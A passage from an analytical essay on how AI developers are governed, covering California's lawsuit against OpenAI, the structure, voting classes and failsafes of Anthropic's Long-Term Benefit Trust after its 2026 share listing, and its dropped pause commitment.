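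Until recently, it was unclear whether the attorneys general would act. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation after the July incident and sued in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants both the company and the Foundation that serves as its guardian. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

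The lawsuit shows that an attorney general is willing to confront one of the state's most valuable companies. It does not yet show that the restructuring agreement works, because Bonta is relying on unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than on the duties of a charity. He also alleges that OpenAI thwarted his inquiry and answered his subpoenas largely with public material. If that is true, the regular meetings have not given the state the information it needs.

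General law does have one advantage, which is that it can cover companies without guardians. Fried and Reiter point out that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little if unguarded competitors rush into whatever the guarded ones give up. In the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, restraint likewise usually failed unless the rule bound every player. An attorney general's powers over charities reach OpenAI because of its unusual history, but nuisance law can apply to any developer that endangers Californians.

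However, attorneys general also have loyalties to their own states. Voters in California and Delaware elect theirs every four years, and those voters are a tiny part of "all of humanity". The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to remain in California alongside its promises on safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, half of it connected with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's financial stake in the industry, but a successor might not.

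The office of attorney general will probably outlast OpenAI, but its agreement with OpenAI may not. The two parties can end it at any time by mutual written consent. The Foundation's control of the company also depends on a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may decide to give up. Fried told Gioino that if investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to sell shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms. Requiring a court to approve any change after a public hearing would make it harder for a future board and attorney general to bargain away the safeguards in private.

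## Anthropic's trust and its founders' control

Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, which OpenAI has yet to do. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but buyers got very little control over the company. Most of the control belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, and to seven of its founders, who together cast just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters.

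### How the trust works

The trust is based on an economic argument. Customers, employees and suppliers can demand terms that reflect the harms a company imposes on them, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot demand compensation for a risk. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve outsiders worse as these externalities grow, and thinks AI's could be larger than any before. People born in 2150 cannot bargain at all, since the company may be gone before they are born.

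Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public's interests against profit. But they have little incentive to do so if only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 Anthropic therefore created a new class of stock, Class T, for a trust whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The stock has almost no investment value, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

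Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it is a purpose trust. Most trustees look after property for particular people, but Anthropic's must see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This is a weaker standard than the one OpenAI accepted for safety and security, which requires directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests.

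Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing so. They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of actions that would significantly change the company. Anthropic expects them to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme events. For instance, they might make sure the company's leaders have more reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks than to be first to market.

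The trust's design does poorly on the test of voice. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They mention nobody who could do so for the public. The company and its stockholders would also bear the cost if the trustees did their job. At OpenAI, by contrast, an attorney general can sue on behalf of "all of humanity" if the nonprofit's directors neglect their mission.

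### A majority that took three years

Anthropic first wrote a version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, as a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, it asked lawyers to look for weaknesses in the design. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a chance to correct mistakes before handing over full power.

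The trustees used their power slowly. They elected the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps to the board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board.

Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, had trouble identifying the directors who made up the trust's majority. A majority of the seven-member board required four, and Anthropic had publicly named only three as the trust's choices. The fourth might have been Chris Liddell, a former White House official who joined in February, but the announcement of his appointment had not mentioned the trust. Kingston came to think the company was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. If so, the trust's majority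 depended on one of the executives it was supposed to oversee. Kreps left the board on 22 May, 38 days after Anthropic announced the majority, which by Kingston's count left the trust with three of six directors.

The trust's majority on the board came more than a year before the deadline. But stockholders elected most of Anthropic's directors while it grew from a small laboratory into one of the most valuable companies in the world.

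### From AI safety to economics and national security

Two of the five original trustees had worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three ran charities. By mid-2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the other trustees by then as Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, and Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee.

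Kingston thinks the trust now covers foreign policy and economic disruption well, and the loss of control over AI less well. This is a large change in under three years, and it bears on the test of interest. The trust's written purpose hasn't changed, but each group of trustees decides which dangers deserve attention, and trustees who know most about jobs and foreign policy will probably spend more time on those. Meanwhile, Christiano has joined the safety committee that can delay OpenAI's models.

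The change may matter less than it seems. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so Bernanke has at least taken the possibility of extinction seriously. For lock-in, people who understand armies and constitutions may be more useful than engineers.

Anthropic's trustees have less job security than governors of the Federal Reserve, where Bernanke used to work. Fed governors can serve for 14 years, so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment. Anthropic's trustees come up for re-election every year, when their colleagues can quietly drop anyone who has become a nuisance. The remaining trustees must consult the chief executive about a replacement.

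### One share with half the votes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it has promised to employees and others. Bercea reports in *Anthropic IPO* that the first public trade was 34% above that price. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it carry a financial stake? |
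|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | Seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |

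Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, so any four can decide the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors who do not belong to the trust. Issuing more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

The founders also own ordinary shares. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they together hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, or roughly an eighth of the company. At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give 80% to charity, which would still leave each of them with around $4 billion. The trustees' independence from the share price is an advantage over the founders, who, along with their charities, would lose a great deal of money if a long delay reduced the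 company's value.

The founders' voting share does protect the mission from one common threat, a sale to a buyer who does not care about it. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover more difficult. Ben and Jerry's had no such protection when Unilever bought it in 2000. While Anthropic's founders stay united, nobody can buy the company unless they agree. The job of restraining the founders then falls to the trust.

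### Does the trust choose three directors or four?

Press reports differ on how many directors the trust can choose freely. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on a September draft of the prospectus, says the trust would elect four of the seven directors. Stockholders would elect the other three, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela.

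Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of a news story about the later filings, gives a different division, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and only nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. Nasdaq allows executives to serve on the nominating committee of a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board.

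The second account is probably right. It is more specific, and it describes later documents. It also fits *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public filing by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. Both accounts could be true if all four directors legally belong to the trust's class and one seat carries an extra condition. Anthropic could then accurately say that the trust elects a majority, although the trust freely chooses only three directors.

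The condition matters because the trust has no direct power over management. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it cannot dismiss Dario Amodei and can only choose directors who might. Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, and he disagrees:

1. The three directors whom the trust chose freely vote to stop the release.
2. The three whom stockholders elected, with the founders casting most of the votes, support him.
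3. The seventh director decides. The trustees nominated this person, but the nominating committee had to agree, and the trustees cannot replace the director without its consent.
4. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. A tie would normally leave the chief executive free to go ahead.

The founders cannot fill the seventh seat with an ally either, because only the trust can nominate someone. So in a serious dispute, neither side can be sure of winning, and much depends on one person whom both once found acceptable. The trust has much less control of the board than the word "majority" suggests, though more than most AI companies give anyone outside management.

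After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The condition on the seventh seat makes his answer more reliable, which is good for investors. It is good for later generations only if the founders are usually right when they disagree with the trustees.

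### Who can end the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the trust becomes more powerful. Anthropic calls this third route a "failsafe" because it did not expect to get a new kind of institution right at the first attempt.

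Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that the failsafe might defeat the purpose of the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust's details, so outsiders could not tell how many votes it would take to overrule the trustees or who held them. He wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. This complaint was fair, because trustees whom investors can easily dismiss will learn to avoid displeasing them.

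Fried and Reiter see the same failsafe as a strength. Fortune reports that they consider Anthropic's trust a better model than the guardians at Ben and Jerry's and OpenAI because a supermajority of investors can end it. If the supermajority threshold is very low, trustees will be afraid to act, and if it is very high, investors will be unable to end the trust in practice.

Reports before the listing put the threshold at 85% of stockholders' votes. It is unclear whether that figure still applies, or how the founders' share counts towards it. If it does apply and the founders' share carries its usual 50.1% of votes, the founders would need about 70% of everyone else's votes to end the trust. All the other stockholders together would have only 49.9%, so they could not end it without the founders.

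Mowshowitz similarly writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This allocation is a clever way to identify who cares about more than money, but the employees' charities would still receive more if the share price rose.

If Mowshowitz is right, the listing took the failsafe away from outside investors and gave it to the founders and staff. In that case, Stein-Perlman's fear that investors would remove the trust is less pressing, but Fried and Reiter's defence is also weaker, because investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves. On the test of endurance, the trust is now fairly safe from outside investors but much less safe from the founders and staff, whom it is most likely to need to restrain.

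### The promise to pause

Anthropic's record gives some idea of how well its commitments hold up under commercial pressure. In 2023 it published a policy under which it would stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the policy's history with Anthropic's valuation. The binding commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion and was still in place in September 2025, when the company was worth $183 billion. Anthropic removed the commitment at a valuation of $380 billion and filed the first papers for its share sale at $965 billion. Tech Trenches cautions that these dates do not show that the valuation caused the change.

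One defence of the change was that nobody would have followed such commitments in practice. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another critical blog post, replies that even if this is true, it is the problem, because companies would break the promise when keeping it became expensive. It cites a calculation by PitchBook, a financial data company, that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its 2030 revenue reached $345–450 billion. A pause would put that growth in doubt.

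A better argument for dropping the promise is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, later generations may face the same danger from people who take it less seriously. In the pool experiments by Hauser and colleagues, restraint by some players rarely saved the pool. But any developer can use this argument at any time, so a company that accepts it will rarely find a good moment to stop.

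Anthropic could probably afford a pause of some length. It held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the November share sales were set to bring in about $105 billion more. It could also keep selling its existing models while holding back new ones. But Bercea puts its commitments for computing capacity, some of which run until 2036, at about $900 billion, or 11 years of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic needs rapid growth to meet these obligations, and a pause of several years would be very hard to survive.

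Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly. A dry tone is normal in a prospectus, which lawyers write for investors. Because US law punishes companies for misleading investors in a prospectus, this one is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than the company's public essays.

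The trust had not yet appointed a majority of directors in February 2026, so the decision is better evidence about the company than about its current structure. It does count against the durability of the company's commitments, because a written commitment meant for emergencies lasted less than three years and ended while the founders were still in charge.

### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic can point to some sacrifices. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, when it could have sold the model widely. It has also chosen not to develop image and video generators, and The Straits Times quotes its explanation that this directs computing power towards "research and safety priorities". The first decision is better evidence of sacrifice, because a company short of computing power might skip video for purely commercial reasons.

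The most relevant case is a dispute with the US government over the limits Anthropic places on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Department of War suggested it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the company remove the limits. Anthropic told investors that such disputes could cost it revenue.

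Its limits directly address lock-in, since in most accounts a permanent AI-backed regime depends on machines to watch and police the population. The founders could have avoided the dispute by giving way, so their refusal is decent evidence that they care about something besides short-term sales, but it does not show that the trust has any influence. The dispute also showed that a government with the legal power to direct a company's work can override its trustees and founders, whatever its share structure.

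### After the founders

Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure in more detail than most companies. A founder loses membership in Founder LLC by quitting the company, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The special share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or successors remain. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so investors who disliked a decision would normally need two annual elections to replace most of the directors whom stockholders elect. The company has also considered what should happen if somebody with no commitment to the mission obtains the Class T stock. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

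This is close to Hobbes's artificial eternity. It is the strongest part of the case for Anthropic's structure, since most companies built around a founder's ideals have no plan for keeping those ideals after the founder leaves.

The wait could be long, however. All seven founders have stayed since starting the company in 2021. If each had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, it would take about 22 years on average for only two to remain, and at 10% it would take about 11. Replacing departing founders with successors would lengthen the wait. Listed companies have a half-life of about ten years, so a typical one has less than a one in four chance of lasting 22 years.

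By the time the trust takes control, the most important decisions about AI may already have been made. Mowshowitz expects the founders' control to last until well after Anthropic itself expects AI to have transformed everything. Anthropic originally phased in the trust's power on the grounds that outside checks become more important as a company's effects on society grow. The founders instead strengthened their own position just as those effects were becoming very large.

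They could reply that public investors would otherwise hold those votes and would be worse guardians than the people who left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely. This is probably true as long as the founders agree with one another and keep their present aims. But the public would have to trust seven particular people, and a durable stake is supposed to remove that kind of dependence.

### Developers without a guardian

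Most of Anthropic's competitors require trust in even fewer people. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, and Mark Zuckerberg has majority voting control at Meta. Neither company has a body charged with putting a long-term mission above profit. Either man could sacrifice profit for people born in 2150 without shareholders being able to stop him, but nobody inside the company could make him do so, and whoever inherited his shares would have no duty to continue.

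For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject. Shareholders representing people not yet born would have had even less success, because living children have parents who could complain and go to court.

Anthropic's charter states its purpose, and its trustees have a legal duty to pursue that purpose and the right to choose several of the people who run the company. By contrast, Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", was never legally binding, as Head Topics points out, and critics say the company has abandoned it. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee go further than anything other leading developers have done to represent long-term interests in their own governance.

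Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only when the whole industry does. If he is right, even trustees who won every argument inside the company would need governments to make Meta and SpaceX slow down too.
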